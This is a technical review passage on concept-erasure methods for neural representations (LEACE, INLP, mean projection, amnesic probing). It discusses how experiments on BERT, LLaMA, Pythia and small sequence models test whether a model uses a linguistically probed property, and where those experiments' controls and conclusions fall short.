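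For a two-valued property the formula becomes simpler. Let δ be the difference between the two class means and Σ the covariance matrix of h. If Σ is invertible,

LEACE(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction is, up to scale, the best linear estimate of Z from h. LEACE moves each vector along the line joining the class means by an amount that depends on this estimate.

In the example with two noisy copies, δ = (2, 2), and Σ has rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 2). The formula then subtracts (4x1 + x2)/5 from both coordinates, which is the same combination that the best probe used. The result is

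LEACE(x1, x2) = (x1 − x2)(1/5, −4/5).

Since x1 and x2 each contain y once, their difference contains only noise, which is independent of y. LEACE changes h by an average squared distance of 2.4, and mean projection changes it by 2.625.

After complete erasure, models A and B are both right 50% of the time, whereas deleting x1 alone harmed only A. This shows that both models needed some information about y at this layer, but it doesn't show which copy each one used. In this example, the result was certain in advance because y is also the answer to the task, and no model can beat chance on an input that contains no information about the answer.

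In real data the guarantee has two limits. It concerns expected loss, so a linear boundary may still classify better than chance even when no linear probe can achieve lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction. And the class means are equal only on the data used to compute the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs for 85 pairs of attributes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser but averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new ones.

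### When the property correlates with the task

A probe trained to predict Z may use any feature that correlates with Z, and projecting out the probe's direction then damages that feature too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when h consists of two separate blocks, one with features of the task and one with features of the property, and the property's own features separate its values perfectly. Under these assumptions, a probe gains no accuracy by using the task's features.

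A probe trained to predict Z may use the task's features even when it doesn't need them. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, and logistic regression converges to the same boundary under mild conditions if it trains long enough on separable data. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the task's features also separate the values of Z among those nearest examples, the probe will give them some weight, because doing so widens the margin.

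Suppose h = (t, z), where t is a feature of the task and z is the property, and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out gives

t' = 0.64t − 0.48z,
z' = 0.36z − 0.48t.

Each coordinate now contains both features. A model that outputs the sign of t, and so does not use z, would change its answer for an input with t = 0.5 and z = 1, because t' = 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16. By the theorem, later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing. As long as each new probe finds a new direction, the vectors also keep getting shorter, and they may become zero after enough rounds.

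Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the property. They trained each classifier on data in which the property had only one value, the same method Ravichander and colleagues had used to make tense useless. In one task, the classifier decided whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise, and the property was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". In two others, it classified tweets, and the property was the author's gender or race. They froze each classifier and ran INLP on data in which the property was correlated with the task label to varying degrees.

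Since the classifiers ignored the property, a correct removal would have left their accuracy unchanged, and taking a fall in accuracy as a sign of reliance would have been a mistake. In the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero, and in both tweet tasks it fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier was already more sensitive to the property when its accuracy began to fall than it had been at the start.

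The correlation also makes a refitted probe harder to interpret. If task and property agree in 80% of examples, a probe can predict the property with 80% accuracy from the task's features alone, even after a perfect removal. If removal continues until the probe is at chance, it also deletes the task's features.

LEACE does not train a probe, but it has the same difficulty, because a correlation between the property and the task shifts the class means. Suppose the answer y and the property z are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree in 90% of examples. The representation is (t, z), where t is y plus noise with standard deviation 0.5, and the model outputs the sign of t. The model is right 97.7% of the time without using z. The class means for z are (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1), since y usually equals z, and LEACE maps (t, z) to (t − 0.8z, 0).

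In the 90% of examples where y and z agree, the first coordinate is centred on 0.2y instead of y, and the model is right only 65.5% of the time. In the remaining 10%, it is centred on 1.8y, and the model is almost always right. Erasing a property that the model never used therefore lowers its overall accuracy from 97.7% to 69.0%.

### Leakage within task classes

The erased vector in this example still contains information about z. Among the examples with y = +1, the first coordinate is centred on 0.2 if z is +1 and on 1.8 if z is −1, so a probe trained only on those examples could distinguish the two values of z. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had already warned that a whole dataset might be guarded for gender while gender remained recoverable among nurses alone. To counter this, they trained each of INLP's classifiers on the members of one randomly chosen profession.

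He and colleagues proved that the problem is unavoidable for any eraser that equalises the overall class means. Let Y and Z each have two values, and let q be the share of examples with Y = 1. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean vectors of the two task classes, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of examples with Z = 1 in each. Then

Cov(h', Z) = average of Cov(h', Z | Y) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If Y and Z are associated and h' still contains a linear signal for the task, the last term is not zero, so the average covariance within the task classes must be nonzero to cancel it. An eraser can therefore remove the property from the data as a whole or from each task class, but it cannot do both without losing the task's linear signal.

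He and colleagues measured the effect on embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, which passes the usual check. But a classifier that also had access to the diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Much of the remaining signal was nonlinear, since a linear classifier reached only 0.606. Some linear signal remained even when they removed sampling error by fitting the eraser on the test images.

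At the same time, the AUROC of a refitted linear readout for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues changed LEACE to remove only the covariance within each diagnosis. The readout then reached 0.865, and tubes were about as detectable within a diagnosis as before, at 0.767. By design, this version does not provide overall guardedness, since the diagnosis itself reveals a lot about who has a tube. On the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, its advantage was small and not significant in their test.

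These results mean that, in a test of reliance, a probe at chance over the whole dataset does not show that the property is gone. A drop in task performance also does not show that the task needed the property, because the eraser may have removed some of the signal for the task itself.

### What nonlinear probes recover

When the classes have equal means, a linear classifier cannot predict the property, but a nonlinear one may still be able to. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance on the GloVe vectors, an MLP still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found 81.6% in the corresponding test after mean projection, and Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues reported more than 90% after RLACE. For the celebrity photographs, MLPs reached an average AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903 on new images, depending on which network produced the embeddings.

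Belrose and colleagues argue that linear erasure may still be enough for deep networks, because interpretability research has found that these networks often encode features in linear subspaces. But the layers after h are nonlinear, so they could use information that an MLP can still decode after the erasure. If a model's accuracy doesn't drop after linear erasure, the model may not use the property, or it may use information about the property that remains nonlinearly encoded.

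One way to extend erasure is to map h into a larger space of nonlinear features and erase linearly there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. Their method instead trains a sequence of encoders to minimise a measure of dependence that covers all smooth functions of the representation. With a suitable choice of functions, the measure is zero only if the representation and the property are statistically independent. The representation gradually loses information about the task as a result. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, found a similar trade-off with projections. The property became steadily harder to recover as they kept fewer dimensions, and their standard method had to keep few dimensions to erase it.

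In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give conditions under which nonlinear erasure is complete. They train an encoder to turn h into a code that is independent of Z, and a decoder to reconstruct h from the code and Z together. If the code is exactly independent of Z and the reconstruction is exact, the code contains everything in h except Z. The proof assumes that the rest of h is already independent of Z. When the two are dependent, as the tube and the diagnosis are, no method can remove Z completely and keep everything else.

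Such a code suits the original purpose of erasure, since anyone can train a new classifier on it. It is much less useful for testing an existing model, because its coordinates are not those of h, so the model's later layers cannot take it as input. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that one cannot feasibly hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, h could contain the property in encrypted form.

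### Erasing at every layer

Erasure at one layer may not last, because a later layer can turn a nonlinear trace back into a linear one, as in the earlier example where a network multiplied u and v. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE throughout a network. They fit an eraser to the first layer's activations, apply it, run the next layer on the result, fit a new eraser there, and continue to the end. Each erasure changes the activations that follow, so erasers fitted separately on the unaltered model might miss part of the property. INLP would be too destructive to apply at every layer. When researchers tried to remove part of speech from a single layer of BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the property detectable, whereas LEACE deleted 17.

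They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models of the LLaMA and Pythia families, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about four million more to test the models. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions at every layer. They also scrubbed with *spectral attribute removal* (SAL), an orthogonal projection that is identical to mean projection when the property has two values. The table shows each model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

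| Model | Unaltered | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
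| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletion did almost no harm, while LEACE at least doubled the loss of every model. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

How heavily the models rely on part of speech is harder to determine. LEACE and SAL both leave part of speech linearly guarded, yet SAL did much more damage to every model, so the loss of that information cannot account for the difference. Belrose and colleagues conclude that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the models' reliance. LEACE, however, can lengthen vectors, and at certain layers of some models they grew without limit until the researchers blended in enough of SAL's projection to stop the total variance from rising.

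The comparison with token frequency suggests that LEACE's figures are also too high. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still predict from token frequencies, so some of the damage to these three must have another cause, such as later layers receiving activations unlike those in training.

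## Amnesic probing: removal followed by the model's own computation

In amnesic probing, researchers erase a property from a model's activations and run the rest of the model, unchanged, on what is left. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) split a model into an encoder, which produces h, and a classifier, the downstream computation c. They reasoned that if c uses a property, erasing it from h should make the answers worse. If erasing it makes little or no difference, the property arguably contributes little to the model's strategy.

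They tried this on BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words from their context. In the main experiments, h was the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a word, and c was only the final matrix, which scores every word in the vocabulary. They chose six properties: a word's dependency label (its grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object), its fine-grained part of speech, its coarse part of speech, its named-entity label (such as person or place), whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. For each property, they ran INLP until a new probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common value. They then applied c to the erased vectors and counted how often the right word still got the highest score.

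The table gives their accuracies in per cent when BERT can see the word it has to predict. The task is then close to copying, and accuracy is 94% before anything is removed.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe before erasure | Words right after random deletion | Words right after erasure | Words right after erasure, with true labels and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
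| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

Erasing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. Erasing phrase boundaries raised it by 0.2 to 0.3 points, although a linear probe had identified the boundaries with accuracy about 25 points above guessing. Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, part of speech and named entities matter for BERT's word prediction, but that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network.

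### Random deletion as a control

Deleting hundreds of directions may do harm regardless of what they encode. The information control therefore deletes the same number of random directions, and the experimenters count a property as used only if erasing it does more harm than this random deletion. Coarse part of speech passes easily, since random deletion accounts for only 4 of the 32 lost points. The case for dependency labels is much weaker, because erasing them deletes 738 of 768 dimensions, and random deletion alone accounts for 82 of the 87 lost points.

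Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure. The rank correlation had a magnitude of about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. This is a weak test, because with only six properties a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Ranking the properties by loss also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions deleted. After subtracting the loss from random deletion, fine part of speech comes first with 44 points and dependency labels drop to fourth with 5. The correlation with probe accuracy then rises to about 0.6, which is still not significant. Elazar and colleagues declined to rank the properties by importance because they had deleted such different amounts for each. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that decodability does not imply use.

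BERT's mistakes provide further evidence. Harding's account requires a model to fail as one would expect if it had lost the property, and BERT did so for part of speech. In a second version of the experiment, a mask replaced the word in the input, so BERT had to infer it from context. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, against 54.6% after random deletion. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. For example, "and" became "rotate", "of" became "say" and "a" became "final". Of 12,700 places that required a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT put a noun or a verb in 200 before the erasure and 3,982 afterwards. General damage would not obviously produce this pattern.

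Elazar and colleagues argue against using Hewitt and Liang's random word labels as a control, which would mean erasing those labels instead of the real tags. Probes predict the random labels from word identity, so erasing them removes the information BERT needs to predict words. When Elazar and colleagues ran the test anyway, erasing the random labels did less harm than erasing the real property but more than deleting random directions.

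### A refit inside the design

The selectivity control tests whether the erasure also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues attached 32 numbers identifying the word's true label to each erased vector. They enlarged the final matrix to fit the longer vector and trained it while keeping the encoder frozen. If accuracy returned to its original level, they took this as evidence that losing the property was enough to explain the damage.

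This puts a refitted readout into an experiment meant to observe an unchanged model. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a newly trained c that receives both h' and the correct label, so it does not measure how the original c used h.

If a retrained readout does badly even with the true labels, the erasure has removed information that the labels cannot replace. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, and Elazar and colleagues accept that the erasure must have removed unrelated features too. The original accuracy of 94% is too low a benchmark, because adding labels and retraining also improved accuracy on the unaltered vectors, by 3 to 4 points. Against 97% or 98%, recovery is also incomplete for fine part of speech but nearly full for coarse part of speech.

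Full recovery is weaker evidence, partly because the labels can give the readout information that BERT did not have, and the resulting gain can hide a loss of other information. In the masked version, BERT has to infer the part of speech of a hidden word, but the control supplies it. Accuracy after erasing coarse part of speech and adding the labels was 66.5%, up from 57.0% with nothing erased.

The control can also succeed when the model never used the property. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the sign of t and ignores z, projecting out the probe's direction gave

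t' = 0.64t − 0.48z.

This caused mistakes, but a readout that receives the true value of z can compute t = (t' + 0.48z)/0.64 and make none. Accuracy would therefore fall after the erasure and recover fully with the labels, which is the pattern Elazar and colleagues expect from a model that uses z. The labels helped here only because the erasure had mixed z into t.

Retraining c on the erased vectors without any labels would help separate the effect of the labels from the effect of retraining. Kumar and colleagues did something similar with their classifiers that ignored the property. When they retrained the task classifier after every INLP projection, its accuracy fell about as much as the frozen classifier's had. The projections in their experiments had therefore removed the task's own features to an extent that a new linear classifier could not make up for.

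### Properties that return in later layers

If the experimenters erase a property before the last layer, c includes several transformer layers, which can rebuild what is missing. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from the output of one layer, let BERT continue, and trained new probes on each later layer. With the word visible, erasure at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 5.7 to 12.7 points compared with normal, while erasure in the upper part of the network lowered it by 16.6 to 46.4 points. With the word masked, the trend reversed. After erasure at the second layer, probes on the later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, while guessing the most common tag gives 31.8%.

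The property could return in several ways. A later layer may make a nonlinear trace of it linear again. If the vector still identifies the word as "and", a later layer can presumably work out again that it is a conjunction. The property could also return from the vectors of BERT's special tokens, which mark the beginning and end of a text, because Elazar and colleagues left those vectors unaltered.

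Suppose erasing part of speech at the third layer does not affect BERT's predictions. The later layers may not use part of speech, or they may have rebuilt it and then used it as usual. New probes trained on the later layers help distinguish these cases. If the probes perform at chance on every later layer, the unchanged predictions are better evidence that BERT can make its predictions without the property, at least in linear form. If the probes recover the property, the experiment did not test BERT without it. Recovery does not show that BERT uses what it has rebuilt.

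A null result also applies only to the layer where the experimenters intervened. Erasing phrase boundaries at the last layer did no harm, but BERT may have used them only in earlier layers. In the masked version, erasing phrase starts had its largest effects at layers 5 and 7, though these were small, and erasing phrase ends did the most harm at layer 6.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested BERT on a task that requires grammatical number. BERT had to choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys [...] to the movies", where the verb must agree with "boy". They used INLP to erase number, either at the noun or at the position of the masked verb, then measured how well new probes could decode number at the verb's position in later layers and how often BERT chose the right verb. The two measurements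 matched closely, and BERT chose the right verb less often when later layers did not recover the number.

Erasing grammatical number at the noun lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb's position lowered accuracy only in the last few layers. By then, the information had moved from the noun to the verb's position, so erasing it at the noun no longer mattered. Most of it moved indirectly, through other words. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending directly to the noun, accuracy fell by about 10 points, but it fell by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to the noun.

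They also found that BERT encodes the grammatical number of nouns and verbs in different directions. An eraser trained on verbs had no effect at the noun's position, and one trained on nouns had no effect at the verb's position. Someone who had tried only the mismatched eraser would have wrongly concluded that BERT does not use the subject's number.

A null result can be misleading even when features are erased directly before the output. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used natural language inference problems in which one noun phrase replaces another in a sentence. The correct answer depends on only two features: how the two phrases are related (such as whether one is more general than the other), and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses the direction of inference, as a negation does. They erased features from the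 vector that a model's final classifier receives. In one model that solved 79.8% of the problems, erasing both features together changed accuracy by 0.3 points. When they erased the answer itself, the accuracy of linear probes for the answer fell from 78.1% to 40.6%, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Another model lost 16.5 points in the same test.

Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to the small number of directions that INLP deletes when a property has only two or three values. Deleting equally few random directions does no harm either, so it is not a useful baseline. The 78% accuracy is also puzzling, because if the model's final classifier were linear, it would itself be a linear probe that still finds the answer that often. Either the classifier uses nonlinear traces of the answer, or INLP's probes missed a linear signal. Rozanova and colleagues propose *mnestic*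 probing instead, which keeps only the directions that the probes found and deletes all the others. They report that its results agree better with the logic of the task.

Redundancy can also produce false negatives. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much information the vectors in BERT's fourth layer contain about a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence. One half of the vector held 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the other half 2.6, and the whole vector 2.7, so the halves contain largely the same information. As in the example with two copies of y, an intervention guided by a probe that relies on one copy has no effect on a model that uses the other. Tucker and colleagues therefore trained probes with a random part of the input switched off, so that the probes had to use every copy. Interventions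 guided by these probes changed the output of some models in which earlier methods had found no use of syntax. INLP's repeated rounds solve part of this problem, but they don't remove copies at positions where the experimenters don't intervene.

In a survey, Barez, Elazar and colleagues describe the method more cautiously than the original paper did. They still treat a substantial fall in performance as a sign that the removed information contributed to the behaviour. But they warn that unchanged performance does not show that the information is unused, because redundant representations or other pathways may preserve the behaviour.

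### The same experiment with other erasers

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the BERT experiments with INLP and two newer erasers. It covers three of the six properties because the data for the others were not available. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly when they were visible in its input, which was 94.1% before erasure. Each random row shows the effect of deleting as many random directions as the eraser listed above it deletes.

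| Removal | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, same number as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random, same number as mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, same number as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion now did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties. The original rule no longer gave any evidence that BERT uses dependency labels or fine part of speech. This contradicts the original result for fine part of speech, where random deletion left accuracy at 56.5%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to random factors in INLP, such as its starting weights, which affect how many rounds it needs. Their runs deleted 765 directions for this property, compared with 585 in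 the original.

The size of these deletions makes the comparison almost meaningless. For dependency labels, INLP produced 779 directions, but BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. The same number of independent random directions spans the whole space, so the control erased everything. Random deletion gave the same 4.67% accuracy in the other cases with more than 768 directions, which were the original masked experiment (820) and the masked reproduction (900). This is presumably the accuracy of predicting the same word every time.

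INLP's directions can overlap, so it may delete less than the control. In the masked reproduction, removing 738 INLP directions for dependency labels lowered the rank of the data, the number of independent dimensions it occupies, by only 425. The average cosine similarity between old and new vectors, which is 1 if their direction is unchanged, was 0.50 after INLP and 0.19 after random deletion. One would expect a value near 0.2 if only 30 of the 768 dimensions were left. The control therefore removed more than INLP did, so its larger effect does not show that BERT doesn't use the property. The larger effect does support the conclusion of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues that INLP's results for these two properties cannot establish a causal link.

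Mean projection and LEACE delete at most one direction per label, so at most 12 for coarse part of speech. Both did more harm than random deletion for all three properties, including in the masked version. But random deletion is a rather lenient control here, because a random direction usually contains little of the variation between words, and deleting 12 of them barely changes a vector. In the masked version, the cosine similarity to the original vector was 0.99 after random deletion and 0.93 after LEACE. A stricter control would match the distance moved as well as the number of directions.

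With LEACE, the loss for coarse part of speech was 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 for its random control, 32.2 in the original experiment and 21.2 in the repetition with INLP. Refitted probes would not have predicted such different effects. After INLP, mean projection and LEACE, linear probes for coarse part of speech scored 33.9%, 24.1% and 25.9%, all close to or below the 31.8% that comes from guessing the most common tag. Since LEACE made the property about as hard to decode with a loss of only 3.9 points, the larger losses must come partly from other changes the other erasers made.

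The order of the properties changes too. The original experiment showed the largest loss for dependency labels, but with LEACE the largest loss is for fine part of speech (23 points), followed by dependency labels (7) and coarse part of speech (4). As in the original experiment, erasing any of the three properties lowers accuracy, and accuracy falls most on function words. LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points and on conjunctions by 60, but did not lower it on nouns or verbs. The samples behind this breakdown by word class seem to be small, since accuracy on pronouns and particles was exactly 100% before the erasure.

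Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also repeated the selectivity control. With the true labels and a retrained readout, accuracy was between 96.6% and 96.8% for every property after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP, it was 87.1% for dependency labels and 92.2% for fine part of speech, consistent with other evidence that INLP removes too much. They gave more emphasis to the gain from adding the labels, which was over 80 points in every case, but these gains are hard to interpret because the control required changing the readout's architecture. After mean projection for coarse part of speech, the new readout's accuracy before training was only 0.2%, compared with 86.9% for the original readout. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from restoring a working readout.

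The choice of eraser also affects where in the network a property seems to matter. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase coarse part of speech with the word visible. The effect was largest at layer 11, where the model's accuracy fell 41 points more than it did after random deletion. Probes could decode the property with over 80% accuracy at every layer, and earlier work based on probes had placed it mainly in the lower layers. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment for *LEACE*, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11 and only mild effects before layer 8. The two INLP results may differ because Elazar and colleagues subtracted the effect of deleting equally many random directions, whereas the random baseline in *LEACE* deleted only 18, far fewer than INLP did.

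After LEACE, BERT's vectors still contain part of speech in a form that a linear probe for 12 tags cannot find but that can be recovered from the model's own output. After the erasure, c still named 90.2% of the words correctly, and most words have one usual part of speech, so looking up each named word in a dictionary would recover the property for most of the text. *LEACE* notes that a second classifier can recover an erased property in this way from the output of a linear one. The small effect of LEACE therefore does not mean that BERT can name words almost as well without information about their part of speech.

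Complete erasure would necessarily have a large effect. If h' contained no information about part of speech, the word c names would have the right part of speech no more often than a blind guess, which is at most 31.8% of the time. If every word had only one part of speech, c could then name at most 31.8% of the words correctly, however it works. Tested on the same property, the same c scores 90% after LEACE and 62% after the original INLP run, and would score at most about 32% after an ideal erasure. The loss in an amnesic experiment therefore depends on what the model uses, how much of the property the eraser leaves behind in nonlinear form, and how much else it deletes.

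## Deleting a single probe direction and refitting the probe

Complete erasure can take hundreds of deletions, so researchers often delete only the direction that one probe found and measure what the model loses. Jiang examined what this simpler experiment can establish, using three tasks in which the probed property is also the model's answer. In Parity, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the model predicts at every position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S3, each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model predicts which of the six possible arrangements results. In Dyck-2, the input is a sequence of brackets of two types, and the model predicts how many are open, from 0 to 10.

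Jiang trained five kinds of network on each task: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which also process a sequence by updating an internal state. Each network had four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and used vectors of 128 numbers. Training each kind of network on each task with four random seeds gave 60 runs. In each run, Jiang fitted a linear probe for the correct answer, projected its direction out of h, let the model continue, and fitted a new probe to the altered vectors.

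In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. The models' own accuracy varied much more. Deleting the direction could cost a model about a third of its accuracy on Dyck-2, but it cost almost nothing on Parity. Jiang reports these losses as a share of the accuracy above chance,

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance),

and on Parity and S3 they were between 0 and 4.9%. The refitted scores therefore gave almost no indication of how much the models had lost.

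An earlier version of *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* concluded from such deletions that readable directions were "often functionally necessary". The current version concludes that deleting one direction cannot support a claim about necessity either way. An appendix still lists losses of 19% to 69% from deleting the probe's direction, including 19% and 32% on Parity. These figures don't match the main results and seem to be left over from the earlier analysis.

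### Why the new probe recovers

Jiang's two-copy example, h = (y, y), depends on a probe that ignores the second copy. Most researchers penalise large weights when they fit a probe, and for a given output the penalty is smallest when the two identical copies have equal weights. The probe's direction is then (1, 1), and deleting it leaves (0, 0), so having two copies is not enough to protect y from a single deletion.

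A small change is enough to bring the problem back. Let h = (y, 2y), and suppose the researcher rescales each coordinate to the same variance before fitting the probe, as Jiang did. The rescaled coordinates are identical, so the probe weights them equally, which in the original units gives the direction (1, 0.5). Projecting it out leaves

h' = (−0.6y, 1.2y),

from which a new probe recovers y perfectly. The class means differ along (1, 2), and deleting that direction would have left (0, 0).

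*LEACE* proved that linear erasure requires equal class means, so deleting one direction can succeed only if all the class means lie on a line parallel to it. Parity has two classes, so one deletion is enough if it is along the difference between their means. The six class means in S3 can span five dimensions, and the eleven in Dyck-2 can span ten, so one deletion will usually fail whichever direction the researcher picks. Jiang's 58 recoveries therefore largely result from how probe directions are chosen, and they reveal little about how the networks work.

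The same thing had already happened with probes for truth. In 2023, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* examined *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using labelled examples. In UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, deleting the CCS direction lowered the accuracy of a new CCS probe only from 92% to 91%. Twenty successive probes, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones, did almost as well as the first. But deleting the difference between the means of the true and false statements lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. The post concluded that CCS is poorly suited to ablation experiments.

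Removing more directions makes a property harder to decode only if those directions carry information about it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), deleting whole subspaces that captured differences between languages still left the language of a maths problem linearly decodable. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared two erasers on probes that detect correctness from a model's activations. In all five models, RLACE lowered the probes' AUROC from 0.77–0.94 to about 0.5, while 32 rounds of INLP left it at 0.58–0.75. The paper presents the RLACE result as confirmation that the deleted subspace is necessary for detecting correctness. This claim concerns the detector, since the test did not measure whether the models' own answers got worse.

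### Deleting a whole subspace

Jiang next used INLP to delete directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. As a control, Jiang deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives averages over four seeds for Parity, where chance is 0.50, and S3, where it is 0.17.

| Network | Parity: directions deleted | Parity: new probe's accuracy | Parity: model's relative loss | S3: directions deleted | S3: new probe's accuracy | S3: model's relative loss |
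|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 96 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 97 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 100 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| GRU | 100 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

In nine of the ten cases, the model lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of its above-chance accuracy, while random deletion removed at most 0.04. Jiang concludes that the models need these representations, and that single-direction ablation had not shown this because it left the property in place.

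For most of the table, this conclusion is stronger than the evidence. In seven of the ten cases, at least one run reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. The LSTM on Parity lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy even though a new linear probe still recovered parity 86% of the time. Because much of the information about parity remained, this failure shows only that the LSTM depended on the deleted directions, not that it fails without that information.

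Erasure finished in every run in only three cases. Mamba-2 lost almost everything on Parity and S3. Mamba lost 0.46 on Parity, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across seeds.

The random control is easy to pass here, as it was in the BERT experiments. On Parity, a few directions account for most of the variation in the last layer. Suppose h is roughly y times a fixed vector v, and the model answers with the sign of v·h. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 shrinks v·h to about 22% of its size but doesn't change its sign, so accuracy stays the same. The control shows that deleting many dimensions doesn't by itself lower accuracy, but it doesn't show that the erasure removed only parity.

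On Dyck-2, erasure reached the limit in every run, and deleting 100 random directions also caused relative losses of 0.31 to 0.64. Jiang therefore compared erasure with random deletion at 32 directions. Erasure caused losses of 0.83 in the transformer, 0.67 in Mamba-2 and 0.56 in Mamba, while random deletion caused losses below 0.04 in all three. The result is weaker for the recurrent networks. The LSTM lost 0.57 with erasure and 0.28 with random deletion, and the GRU lost 0.73 with erasure and 0.14 with random deletion.

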